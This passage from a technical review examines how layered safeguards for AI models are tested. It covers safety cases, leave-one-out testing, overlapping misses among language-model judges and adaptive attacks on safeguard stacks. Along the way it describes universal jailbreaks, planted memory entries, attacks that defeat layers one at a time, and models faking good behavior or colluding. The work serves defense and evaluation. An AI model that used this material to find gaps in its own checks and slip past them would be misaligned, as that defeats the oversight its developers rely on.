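| Assistant with safeguards | 90 | 10% | 0.05 |

The assistant adds 0.24 successes a year without safeguards and 0.04 with them. The developer multiplies the second figure by the damage per success and compares the result with the risk it will tolerate.

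Measuring effort captures how much work an attacker saves by reusing a jailbreak, which a miss rate leaves out. A universal jailbreak is a recipe that gets almost any request answered. An attacker who takes 20 days to find one has done almost all the work of getting past the safeguards by the first answer, so the 60 answers take about 50 days instead of 90. A stack that blocks nearly every attempt during those 20 days could have a very low measured miss rate and still provide much less protection than one that makes every request difficult.

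Testing continues after release, because many more people are then looking for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example values, the risk exceeds the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, so a month is fast enough in that case, though it would be too slow for an attack that takes only days.

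Clymer and colleagues call the risk calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that this kind of safety case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm. Delay then does little to reduce the risk, and the developer again has to show that the joint miss rate is very low.

### Which claims need which evidence

The tree below adapts their argument to a three-layer stack of refusal training, an output classifier and account bans. STACK marks evidence from the assembled system, LAYER marks evidence from one layer at a time, and OTHER marks evidence that doesn't come from testing safeguards.

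```
The assistant adds less risk than the developer tolerates
├─ It could add serious risk only by the listed route          OTHER
├─ Evading the safeguards takes attackers long enough
│  ├─ Testers needed at least H hours per answer, with
│  │  refusal training and the output classifier both on       STACK
│  ├─ Each ban costs an attacker at least B hours              LAYER
│  ├─ The tested system matches the released one               STACK
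│  ├─ The testers are at least as able as real attackers       OTHER
│  └─ The risk model does not understate the risk              OTHER
└─ The safeguards keep working after release
   ├─ Each layer still catches known harmful prompts           LAYER
   ├─ Testers keep attacking the live system                   STACK
   └─ The developer can correct a problem within a month       OTHER
```

No claim in this tree requires refusal training or the output classifier to have a particular miss rate. A developer could release the product without measuring either one, as long as the two worked well enough together. Evidence about individual layers is needed only for bans, which the main test leaves out, and for the routine checks that detect when a layer has stopped working.

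### What a good result can hide

Testing a strong stack produces few failures to learn from. If the stack misses 1 case in 10,000, a red team that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. The developer can then conclude that the miss rate for attacks of that kind is below about 0.3%, but doesn't learn which layer is weakest or what to repair.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards, but one of them, a guard model, stopped almost every attack. Any method of predicting the stack's miss rate would have looked accurate if it returned a number near zero. They therefore also tested the stack without the guard model, and enough attacks then succeeded to compare predictions with results.

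A good result can also come from one layer alone. *MutMem* (2026), a study of defenses for AI agents with long-term memory, adds protections one after another. In the attack, an adversary plants false entries for the agent to retrieve. Without the protections, the agent selected planted entries for 94 of 100 targets. The first protection, a signed label on each entry, removed all of them. The next, a detector, changed nothing in 200 comparisons, and the last never had anything to act on. The full stack therefore passed the test without providing evidence that the last protection works.

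If the attackers then find a way to forge the labels, the developer will be depending on a layer whose performance nobody has measured. The standalone view is stronger in this case.

### Leave-one-out testing

Supporters of end-to-end testing can reply that developers should also test the stack with parts missing. In leave-one-out testing, they switch off one layer, repeat the end-to-end test, switch the layer back on, and do the same for the next. Here are invented results for two stacks that are equally good when complete:

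| Layers switched off | Stack 1: misses in 10,000 cases | Stack 2: misses in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal training | 20 | 1 |
| Input classifier | 25 | 2 |
| Output classifier | 30 | 900 |

In stack 2, the output classifier provides nearly all the protection, so its developer should test it about as thoroughly as a lone safeguard and can test the other two layers much less. In stack 1, each layer has real backup from the others. In a veto arrangement, the miss rate with a layer switched off equals that layer's Birnbaum importance, a measure from fault tree analysis. The developer can measure it this way without assuming that the layers fail independently. Leave-one-out testing can therefore justify credit for a particular layer, based on measurements of the stack that contains it.

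Removing layers one at a time can still mislead. If two layers catch the same cases, switching off either one alone changes nothing, and a developer might conclude that neither matters. Testers have to switch off both at once to find such pairs. A stack of ten layers has 10 single removals, 45 pairs and 1,024 on/off combinations in all. *NRT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI operators in simulated control rooms, has ten optional guardrail layers that researchers can switch on and off, although dependencies between the layers rule out some combinations.

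"Off" can also mean several things in a cascade. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined a gateway called BARBICAN that their own group had built to screen AI agents' tool calls. Its early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier, the arbitrator. The gateway blocks nearly everything that the arbitrator doesn't clear. They ran 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, with the arbitrator switched off in three ways:

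- If the gateway treated borderline prompts as allowed, 674 decisions changed.
- If it left them unresolved, 135 changed.
- If it used its built-in fallback, which treats a missing verdict as "harmful", 12 changed.

Most of the effect in the first figure came from changing how the gateway handled the prompts, because prompts marked as allowed escaped the rule that blocks unresolved ones. A developer who reported only that figure would think the arbitrator was catching hundreds of attacks.

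Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend a second kind of test, in which the layer stays connected but always gives the same answer. When the arbitrator always answered "harmless", the gateway missed 140 more attacks. When it always answered "harmful", the gateway caught 12 more attacks and blocked no additional harmless prompts. The arbitrator's answers could therefore affect at most 152 decisions, all of them about attacks, so no classifier in that position could have beaten one that always answered "harmful". Neither correcting a fault in the arbitrator nor replacing it with a much stronger classifier made much difference, so testing it more deeply would have been a waste of effort.

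BARBICAN is a single system with unusually strict rules for releasing a prompt, but the same pattern appeared in a cascade of public classifiers whenever the early stages sent the later one almost only attacks. The problem may be common, because evaluations of 16 of the 19 layered defenses in the paper's sample measured contributions by removing or isolating parts. Only one evaluation fully stated what happened to the inputs of a removed part, and none tried a constant answer.

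The BARBICAN runs also include a mild case of layers that compensate for each other. Switching off a memory of known attacks reduced detections by 258, and switching off the stage that sets thresholds reduced them by 815. Fixing the arbitrator at "harmful" increased them by 12. These individual effects add up to a loss of 1,061 detections, but making all three changes at once reduced detections by 1,181.

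### What leave-one-out testing costs

Testing a three-layer stack with a fixed set of prompts and automatic grading takes four runs, one with the full stack and three that each leave out a different layer. Developers can often avoid some of these runs by having every layer record its result even after another has blocked the request. A single run then shows what would have happened if any one filter had been missing. This doesn't work for refusal training, because when the model refuses, the output classifier has no harmful answer to check. Refusal training is also part of the model and can't be switched off, so testers have to substitute a version of the model that answers everything.

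Human red teaming takes more work because testers adapt their attacks to the layers they face. The developer can't reuse a log from the complete stack and has to run a new campaign with each layer removed in turn. If one campaign takes 500 expert hours, testing a three-layer stack takes up to 2,000 hours and a ten-layer stack up to 5,500.

The extra campaigns can be shorter, because a weakened stack fails sooner. If removing a layer raises the miss rate to 1 in 100, a few hundred randomly chosen cases will probably include some misses. The developer can also learn from those misses which attacks the missing layer has to stop. A developer can sensibly run the automated version for every layer first and save the expert campaigns for the layers that seem to matter most.

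### When a result expires

An end-to-end result applies only to the configuration tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven safeguards in another order as a different system, so the old estimate doesn't transfer to it. Applied strictly, this rule would make end-to-end evidence almost useless for the stack in Clymer and colleagues' example, because its developer retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours.

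They include the retraining in the test. The developer retrains every 24 hours or after a tester has obtained three answers, whichever comes first, because experts judge that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. The evidence then covers the stack and its repair process, and continued red teaming shows whether the process still works. This approach is reasonable for routine patches but wouldn't cover a new model.

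Some changes can't make a veto arrangement less safe. If a developer adds a filter that can only block, or lowers the score at which an existing one blocks, the stack will still stop every harmful case it stopped before. The earlier miss rate is still a valid upper limit, and only false refusals need new tests. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because a classifier that learns to catch a new attack may start missing an old one.

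No standard says which changes to an AI stack require which tests. These arguments would support a schedule like this:

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A filter becomes stricter, with nothing else changed | False refusals |
| Routine retraining of one layer | That layer's own tests, and all recorded attacks against the whole stack |
| New order, routing or rule for unresolved cases | End-to-end and leave-one-out tests |
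| New underlying model | Dangerous-capability tests, end-to-end tests and leave-one-out tests |
| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak | End-to-end tests and the risk estimate, within the response time |
| No known change | End-to-end tests at regular intervals |

The layer tests in the second row are most useful when a developer updates one layer often. They require few resources and catch obvious damage before testers attack the whole stack again.

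For BARBICAN, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also propose an automatic check that runs after code changes and flags any stage whose output can't affect the outcome. Sending known harmful prompts to a stage wouldn't reveal this fault, because the stage might produce the correct output even if the rest of the system didn't use it.

Lee and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on a model that another company updates on its own schedule, so the version that passed the tests can disappear without notice. Some of Yang's judges, for example, ran on an older model than he had requested. A company that relies on such a model has to at least record which model produced each answer and treat an unexpected version as a reason to retest.

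Such companies also put the model into their own stack, so the original developer's end-to-end result doesn't apply. They need evidence about the model as a component, including how well it refuses harmful requests by itself. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, report that the developers of the most advanced models do not supply component safety cases of this kind. A layer's results are easier to reuse than a stack's, which strengthens the case for testing layers individually when different companies own them.

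### How much confidence the argument can carry

A safety case can be wrong even if the end-to-end test was flawless, for example because the testers were less skilled than real attackers. Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, treats such doubts systematically by recording each reason a claim might be false as a "defeater". For the stack above, one defeater might be that the testers wrote only in English. The developer investigates and either refutes the doubt with evidence, such as results from attacks in other languages, or changes the system or the argument. Any remaining doubt has to be judged as a residual risk.

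Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to part of an inability case for cyberattacks. The part had seven components, and the conclusion held only if all seven did. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

They doubt anyone could justify such high confidence in judgments about uncertain outcomes. Each claim added to the structure can break the conclusion.

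The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has ten claims that rest directly on evidence. If a developer were 95% sure of each, and the doubts were independent, they would be about 60% sure of the conclusion. Even if extra tests made one claim certain, that confidence would rise only to 63%. Beyond some point, then, a developer gains more from checking whether the testers were good enough, or whether the tested system matches the released one, than from adding end-to-end tests.

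Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much they would reduce confidence, whether they would break the argument's logic, how likely they are to be right, and how much work they would take to resolve. They also want outsiders to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. They found their probabilities, which depend on judgment, hard to establish, but the exercise still helped to improve the safety case.

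Some safety engineers think AI safety cases rely too heavily on testing at release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that these cases present a system as safe because its developer found no problems at deployment. They argue that in aviation, a system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step in the safety argument. They also warn that separate safety cases for separate stages of development can hide how those stages affect each other. They would therefore agree that the whole system matters, but wouldn't accept an end-to-end test as the main evidence that it is safe.

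Barrett and colleagues note that confidence may also rise if two different arguments support the same claim. For example, a developer might use both red-team results and records of attacks on the live system to argue that attackers need a long time to succeed. As with safeguard layers, the gain depends on how independently the two arguments can fail. If both rely on the same classifier to decide which attacks succeeded, one blind spot in the classifier could make both wrong.

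## Whether AI safeguard layers miss the same cases

Researchers have begun to measure how often safeguards built on language models miss the same cases. Yang's study of layers that check an AI agent's actions provides the most direct evidence. Several larger studies compare the mistakes of general-purpose models.

### A list of rules and four judges

An agent with tools may delete a database or publish a password with a single command, so developers add layers that check each action before it runs. Yang collected 1,119 actions, each labeled "allow", "warn" or "block". His miss rates cover only the 560 labeled "block".

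Yang ran five layers on them. One is a list of 174 rules from AgentTrust, a tool for screening agents' actions, and each rule matches a suspicious pattern in the action's text. The other four are judges, which are general-purpose language models (GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models) that read the action and return a verdict. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because it often revealed the answer. No attacker adapted to the layers, so the results cover only ordinary test cases.

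| Pair | Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate if independent | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |

The two judges each miss 59 actions, and both miss 29 of the same ones. Their joint miss rate is nearly five times what the product rule predicts, and the correlation phi between their misses is about 0.43. For the rules and a judge, the joint miss rate almost exactly matches the product rule's prediction, but it is based on only seven actions that both missed. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, so the true rate could be nearly twice the prediction.

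### How many layers a pair is worth

Yang expresses overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers that would produce the measured joint miss rate if each had the average miss rate of the real ones. The average is the geometric mean g, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). Since n independent layers with miss rate g have a joint miss rate of gⁿ:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln g

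For the two judges, g is 0.1054 and the joint miss rate is 0.0518:

n = ln 0.0518 / ln 0.1054 ≈ 1.32

So two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and the rules plus a judge are equivalent to 2.06 independent layers. On this scale, two independent layers would score 2, and two equally good layers that always missed the same actions would score 1. If one layer is better than the other, the minimum is above 1, because a stack never misses more than its best layer does.

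A layer in this study can also send an action to a human reviewer. Yang counts these escalations as catches in one analysis and as misses in another, because he has no data on what a reviewer would do.

| Pairs | Equivalent layers if an escalation is a catch | Equivalent layers if an escalation is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

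Whether escalations count as catches or misses barely changes these ranges, but it can greatly change a single layer's miss rate. GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% if escalations count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The choice also affects comparisons between larger stacks. If escalations are misses, all four judges together miss 19 actions, while the rules plus any one judge miss 7 to 14. If they are catches, the four judges miss 5 and the rules plus one judge miss 2 to 10, so the rules plus one judge are no longer clearly better. A developer should count an escalation as a catch only if someone will review the action before it runs.

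Yang's measure describes layers at their current miss rates, so using it to set targets for better layers is risky. Suppose two judges together may miss at most 1 action in 10,000. If they were still worth 1.32 layers, each could miss at most about 1 in 1,100, and showing this for both would take roughly 8,000 tests with no misses. But in Yang's data, each judge misses about half of what the other misses. If that share stayed the same as the judges improved, each could miss only about 1 in 4,900. Showing this for both would take about 36,000 tests, more than the 30,000 needed to test the pair as one unit. Using two similar judges might therefore not reduce the amount of testing at all.

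### What a layer adds to a stack

A new layer in a veto arrangement helps only with cases that every existing layer misses:

reduction in joint miss rate = joint miss rate before × share of those cases that the new layer catches

When testers measure a layer alone, they find what share of all harmful cases it catches. The other layers already catch most of those cases, and the layer can catch a very different share of the cases the others miss.

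In Yang's data, the three Claude judges together miss 32 actions if escalations count as misses. GPT-5.5 alone catches 90% of all "block" actions but only 13 of those 32 (41%). The rules alone catch 86% of all "block" actions and 28 of the 32 (88%). Adding the rules to the judges therefore leaves 4 misses, while adding GPT-5.5 leaves 19, even though GPT-5.5 catches more actions on its own.

Yang also added an extra set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. Stacks of three judges and the improved rules missed exactly the same actions as before, although the product rule would predict a miss rate about a fifth lower for any stack that contains the rules. Nearly all the gains came on one group of test cases, and all four judges had already caught every one of those actions. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the "block" actions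 by itself but caught two or three of the actions that each group of three judges had missed.

This counts against the standalone view, as the earlier work on debugging did. It also means that developers who want to give credit can't tell from a layer's own miss rate how much credit it deserves.

### How far the result reaches

The study is a preprint by a single author, who also wrote the technical reports on AgentTrust, the project that the actions come from. AgentTrust's developers used the first group of test cases to tune the rules, and they added new rules when cases in the second group exposed gaps. The rules miss about 6% of the "block" actions in those two groups. In the third group, which covers cloud accounts and other areas that the rules weren't designed for, they miss 52.9%. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate would let through about half of the actions that the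 other layer misses.

The added rules could also have removed overlap between the rules and the judges. To check this, Yang ran the older rules on the second group. Paired with each judge, the older rules scored 1.67 to 1.74 equivalent layers and the newer rules scored 1.66 to 1.82, so the additions explain little of the result.

The two kinds of pair differed less on RedCode-Exec, another team's set of risky code snippets. Every layer missed most of the snippets, and the rules missed 431 of 558. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own cases. Pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19, compared with 0.08 to 0.33 on Yang's cases. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with one another, but a developer who multiplied miss rates on this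 set would have misestimated how often both layers miss the same case, for both kinds of pair.

Yang also failed to establish independence with a formal test. The test uses the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses an action the other missed, divided by the odds that it misses an action the other caught. A ratio of 1 means independence. For the rules and the judge in the first table, a ratio of 2 would mean a joint miss rate of about 2.3% instead of 1.4%. Before running the test, Yang decided to accept independence only if the ratio's 90% confidence interval fell between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs of rules and a judge passed, in most cases because there was too little data.

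Only the upper end of that interval matters for safety, because a ratio below 1 means the layers overlap less than chance would predict. For two of the four pairs, the upper end is below 2 however one counts escalations. This is decent evidence against strong overlap in those pairs, but it doesn't show that the layers are independent.

The basic pattern was fairly stable when Yang collected the judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions. The judges' misses still overlapped heavily with each other and very little with the rules' misses, even though one Claude judge missed 21 actions, whereas a newer version had missed 95. He couldn't determine why the judges overlap. Difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how he measured it, and the rest may or may not come from something else the judges share.

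The study compares only text patterns and chat models, and most of the layers in a chatbot's stack are neither. Probes, trained classifiers and refusal training all learn from examples, so they seem closer to the chat-model judges than to text patterns. Some evidence for this comes from the stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked, where the two most correlated safeguards were probes that read the same model and learned from the same examples (phi 0.65).

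### Different companies, similar mistakes

Using judges from different companies seems to do little to stop them from missing the same cases. In Yang's study, pairs of Claude judges were worth 1.22 to 1.32 layers if escalations count as misses, and pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge were worth 1.34 to 1.44. Even this small gain is uncertain, because GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the model version. Yang also added a DeepSeek judge, recording its version on every call, and its pairs with the other judges were worth only 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

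Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reached a similar result with nine models from seven companies. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. The average phi between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

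effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × phi) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes. The average phi was about 0.44 for judges from the same company, only slightly higher than the 0.39 for judges from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each company, the panel's effective size fell to 1.9 votes.

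These figures are for a majority vote. In a veto arrangement, the panel would fail only on the 51 of the 1,000 items that all nine judges got wrong, about a sixth of the roughly 325 that the average judge got wrong. If the errors were independent, all nine would almost never be wrong on the same item. By Yang's measure, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.6 layers.

The same distinction matters for interpreting *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote got 84.3% right, less than the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed on 1.6%. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on about 3 questions in 100,000, even if each model was wrong half the time. A safeguard stack can't fully benefit from one correct layer, though, because letting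 any layer veto a request also accumulates every layer's false refusals.

Kohli's items are often ambiguous, and the judges might share an interpretation that differs from the majority's, but this doesn't seem to explain most of the panel's shortfall from what independent judges would have achieved. Difficulty, which he measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only about 7% of the shortfall. A finer division of the items explained more, but at least two-thirds of the shortfall remained on all three of his datasets. Yang attributes more to difficulty, perhaps because he measured it by how many other layers made an error, and language models may not find the same items hard as people do.

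Larger studies suggest that the similarity extends beyond judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' published answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

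That 60% is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A developer can't use it to estimate the joint miss rate of a veto arrangement, which depends on how often both layers are wrong. Two layers that can only block or allow always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The figure does show that models from different companies share misconceptions as well as gaps in knowledge.

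Kim and colleagues also looked at what makes two models agree on wrong answers. On the first leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than 5 points. On the second leaderboard, which had mostly smaller open models, the company mattered more than accuracy.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and corrected for accurate models agreeing more often because both are right. The more capable models still made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. If it continues, layers built on better models will each miss less, but combining them will help less.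 Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so the trend may not have continued, although the newer models in Yang's study still overlapped heavily.

Forecasting is another area where models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper puts typical correlations between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

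Safeguards with different names can also work in much the same way. Researchers proposed "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training. Goel and colleagues cite later work which found that it functions much like refusal training. A developer who counted the two as separate mechanisms would probably overestimate how much protection they provide together.

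### Choosing models that differ

If the company name is a poor guide, a developer needs another way to choose layers that fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried file compression. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of answers separately and together. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They compared the results with those for scrambled copies of the answers, to remove any similarity that came only from models using the same characters equally often.

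They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 and those with the least similar scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not help predict these shared errors, since the pairs with the most similar meanings scored 0.141 and those with the least similar scored 0.139.

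A developer can use the method with only a model's outputs, but the association is modest. Even the least similar pairs shared more failures than chance would predict. Tieman and Markou also didn't test whether a stack of dissimilar models fails less often. For now, their method is more useful for choosing which layers to try together than for deciding how much less to test them.

### Failures that nobody can test yet

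All of these studies count mistakes on existing test cases. Dung and Mai are concerned with conditions that might arise only in more capable AI, so they compare safety techniques by argument instead. They consider seven techniques, which are mostly ways of training or designing a model and not filters around it:

- human feedback: people rate the model's answers, and training favors the answers they prefer
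- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles
- weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate: two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge
- representation engineering: developers find and change the internal patterns behind concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals
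- iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one

They ask whether each technique could fail under any of seven conditions. Safety might cost more than developers will pay. Capabilities might become extreme or jump suddenly. A model might learn early on to fake good behavior. Several models might collude. A model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, might start to misbehave much more widely (emergent misalignment). Checking an answer might be no easier than producing it. A model might behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

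Their results are below, with a question mark where they are unsure.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jumps | Faked good behavior | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard-to-check answers | Dangerous behavior in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | safe | may fail | may fail | safe | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| AI feedback | safe | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
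| Weak-to-strong training | safe | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Debate | ? | may fail | safe | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Representation engineering | safe | safe | may fail | safe | safe | safe | may fail |
| Scientist AI | may fail | ? | safe | ? | safe | safe | safe |
| Iterated amplification | may fail | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | may fail |

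The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so combining them gives little protection against those five. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, dangerous behavior in new situations, which six of the seven techniques have. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on using those two together.

Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and some of their ratings conflict with their own reasoning. They rate iterated amplification as safe against faked good behavior and collusion, but also write that it may be prone to both, which would raise its weaknesses from two to four. They conclude in the text that very high capabilities could make Scientist AI fail, but leave this open in the table. Counting shared weaknesses also doesn't measure how correlated failures are, because two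 techniques might be weak against the same condition and still fail on different cases when it arises.

The analysis is most useful for identifying a kind of dependence that ordinary tests can't detect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a future model will learn to fake good behavior, and that two techniques would both fail completely if it did. Otherwise each misses 1% of cases, independently. Tests on today's models, which don't yet have the problem, would show a joint miss rate of 0.01%. But averaged over both possibilities, the joint miss rate is about 10%:

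0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.10

More tests on today's models wouldn't change that figure, because nearly all of it comes from a condition those models don't have. A phi near zero, like the one Yang found for the rules and a judge, is therefore evidence only about the conditions he tested. Developers can create some of the missing conditions. For instance, they could train a model to hide bad behavior and then check which layers still catch it.

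## Whether an adaptive attacker defeats the multiplication argument

Tests of whether rules, judges and other models miss the same cases have mostly used cases that were not written to get past a particular stack. Yang warns that even his nearly independent pairs of layers offer no assurance against an attack aimed at the cases both layers miss. An attacker looks for those cases, so low overlap between layers' misses on a fixed test set may not hold under attack.

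### How an opponent differs from a random fault

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini applied the mathematics of redundant programs to computer security. They argued that probabilities still make sense when failures are deliberate, because the system's owner doesn't know when the next successful attack will come. But intruders who find a hole may use it intensively until someone fixes it, and they control the mix of attacks.

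Their example is a pair of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. Suppose attacks fall into types. Type i makes up a share sᵢ of all attacks, and the two detectors miss fractions aᵢ and bᵢ of it. If their misses are independent within each type, then:

joint miss rate = s₁a₁b₁ + s₂a₂b₂ + …

Here is how this might look for two safeguard layers, with invented numbers:

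| Type of request | Share of the test set | Layer A misses | Layer B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Disguised | 1% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Over the whole test set, layer A misses 1.49% of requests and layer B misses 1.39%, so the product rule predicts a joint miss rate of 0.02%. The measured rate would be 0.21%, because both layers miss disguised requests more often than other requests. An attacker who discovers this will send only disguised requests, and 20% of them will get through, even though the layers haven't changed and their misses are still independent within each type of request.

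A miss rate therefore depends on the mix of attacks as well as the layer. Littlewood and Strigini recommended measuring detectors separately for each category of attack. A developer could then at least base its claim on the worst category instead of the average, though only among the categories that the testers thought of.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a chance p of getting through, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

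1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), combining safeguards strengthens protection, but sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time if they have 10 attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is about 6.7%. A developer that measures misses per attempt could therefore report a 6.7% miss rate for a system that half of attackers get past within 10 attempts.

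For this reason, researchers sometimes measure how much work a redundant defence adds for the attacker. Littlewood and Strigini considered a service that runs on several servers. An attacker who has to break into all N servers needs N times the effort if each has its own well-chosen password, but the extra servers add almost no work if they all share a hidden defect. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, found that using a different key for each of a motor controller's three encrypted channels could greatly increase an attacker's effort, but couldn't make up for a serious weakness in the encryption.

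Gashi and colleagues also warned that redundancy can give attackers more to attack. For example, a language model that judges an agent's actions reads text that the attacker may control, and Yang notes that the attacker can use that text to target the judge.

A second layer multiplies the attacker's work if the attacker must beat both layers at once, but only adds to it if the attacker can beat them one at a time. A door with two locks, each with 100 possible settings, could take an intruder up to 10,000 tries if it gives no sign until both settings are right. If each lock clicks when its own setting is right, the intruder needs at most 200. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a layered pipeline that had completely stopped conventional attacks failed in 71% of cases against an attack aimed at its layers in turn.

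### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared what separate tests predict for a stack with what an adaptive attacker actually gets past it. They used two small open models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Their seven safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter and an anomaly filter, which look for statistically unusual text
- two probes, one on activations from the middle of the model's network and one on activations from nearer its start
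- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers
- a priming prompt, which adds instructions that encourage the model to refuse
- an aggregator, which has the model answer several altered copies of a prompt, checks whether most of the answers are refusals, and returns an answer from the majority

They attacked each safeguard by itself, adapting the attack to it, then did the same to assembled stacks. They ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per result. An automated grader decided whether an answer was harmful enough to count as a success.

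Five of the safeguards can block a prompt outright. On Vicuna, the share they blocked depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| Safeguard | Plain harmful requests | A fixed attack | An adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Anomaly filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Middle probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Early probe | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

A developer that tested only plain requests would find that the middle probe misses 11% of them and the guard model misses 2%, and could multiply these rates to predict a joint miss rate of 0.22%. Against the adaptive attack, the probe misses everything and the guard model misses 4%, so the pair misses 4%, about 18 times the prediction. The likelihood filter could mislead a developer even more, because its miss rate against the fixed attack is zero, which would make the product zero for any stack that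 contains it.

### Which requests get past each layer

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three questions: whether the same requests get past each layer when an attacker targets each one separately, whether two layers fail on the same prompt, and how much gets past the whole stack.

To measure the overlap in requests, they compared the results of the separate attacks. On Vicuna, the correlation phi ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model. These correlations don't clearly show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because two runs of the attack on Vicuna with no safeguards had an average correlation of 0.62. Five pairs exceeded that average, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind it differed from one another by up to 0.094. No pair of safeguards, therefore, clearly failed together more often than two attacks on the unprotected model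 succeeded together.

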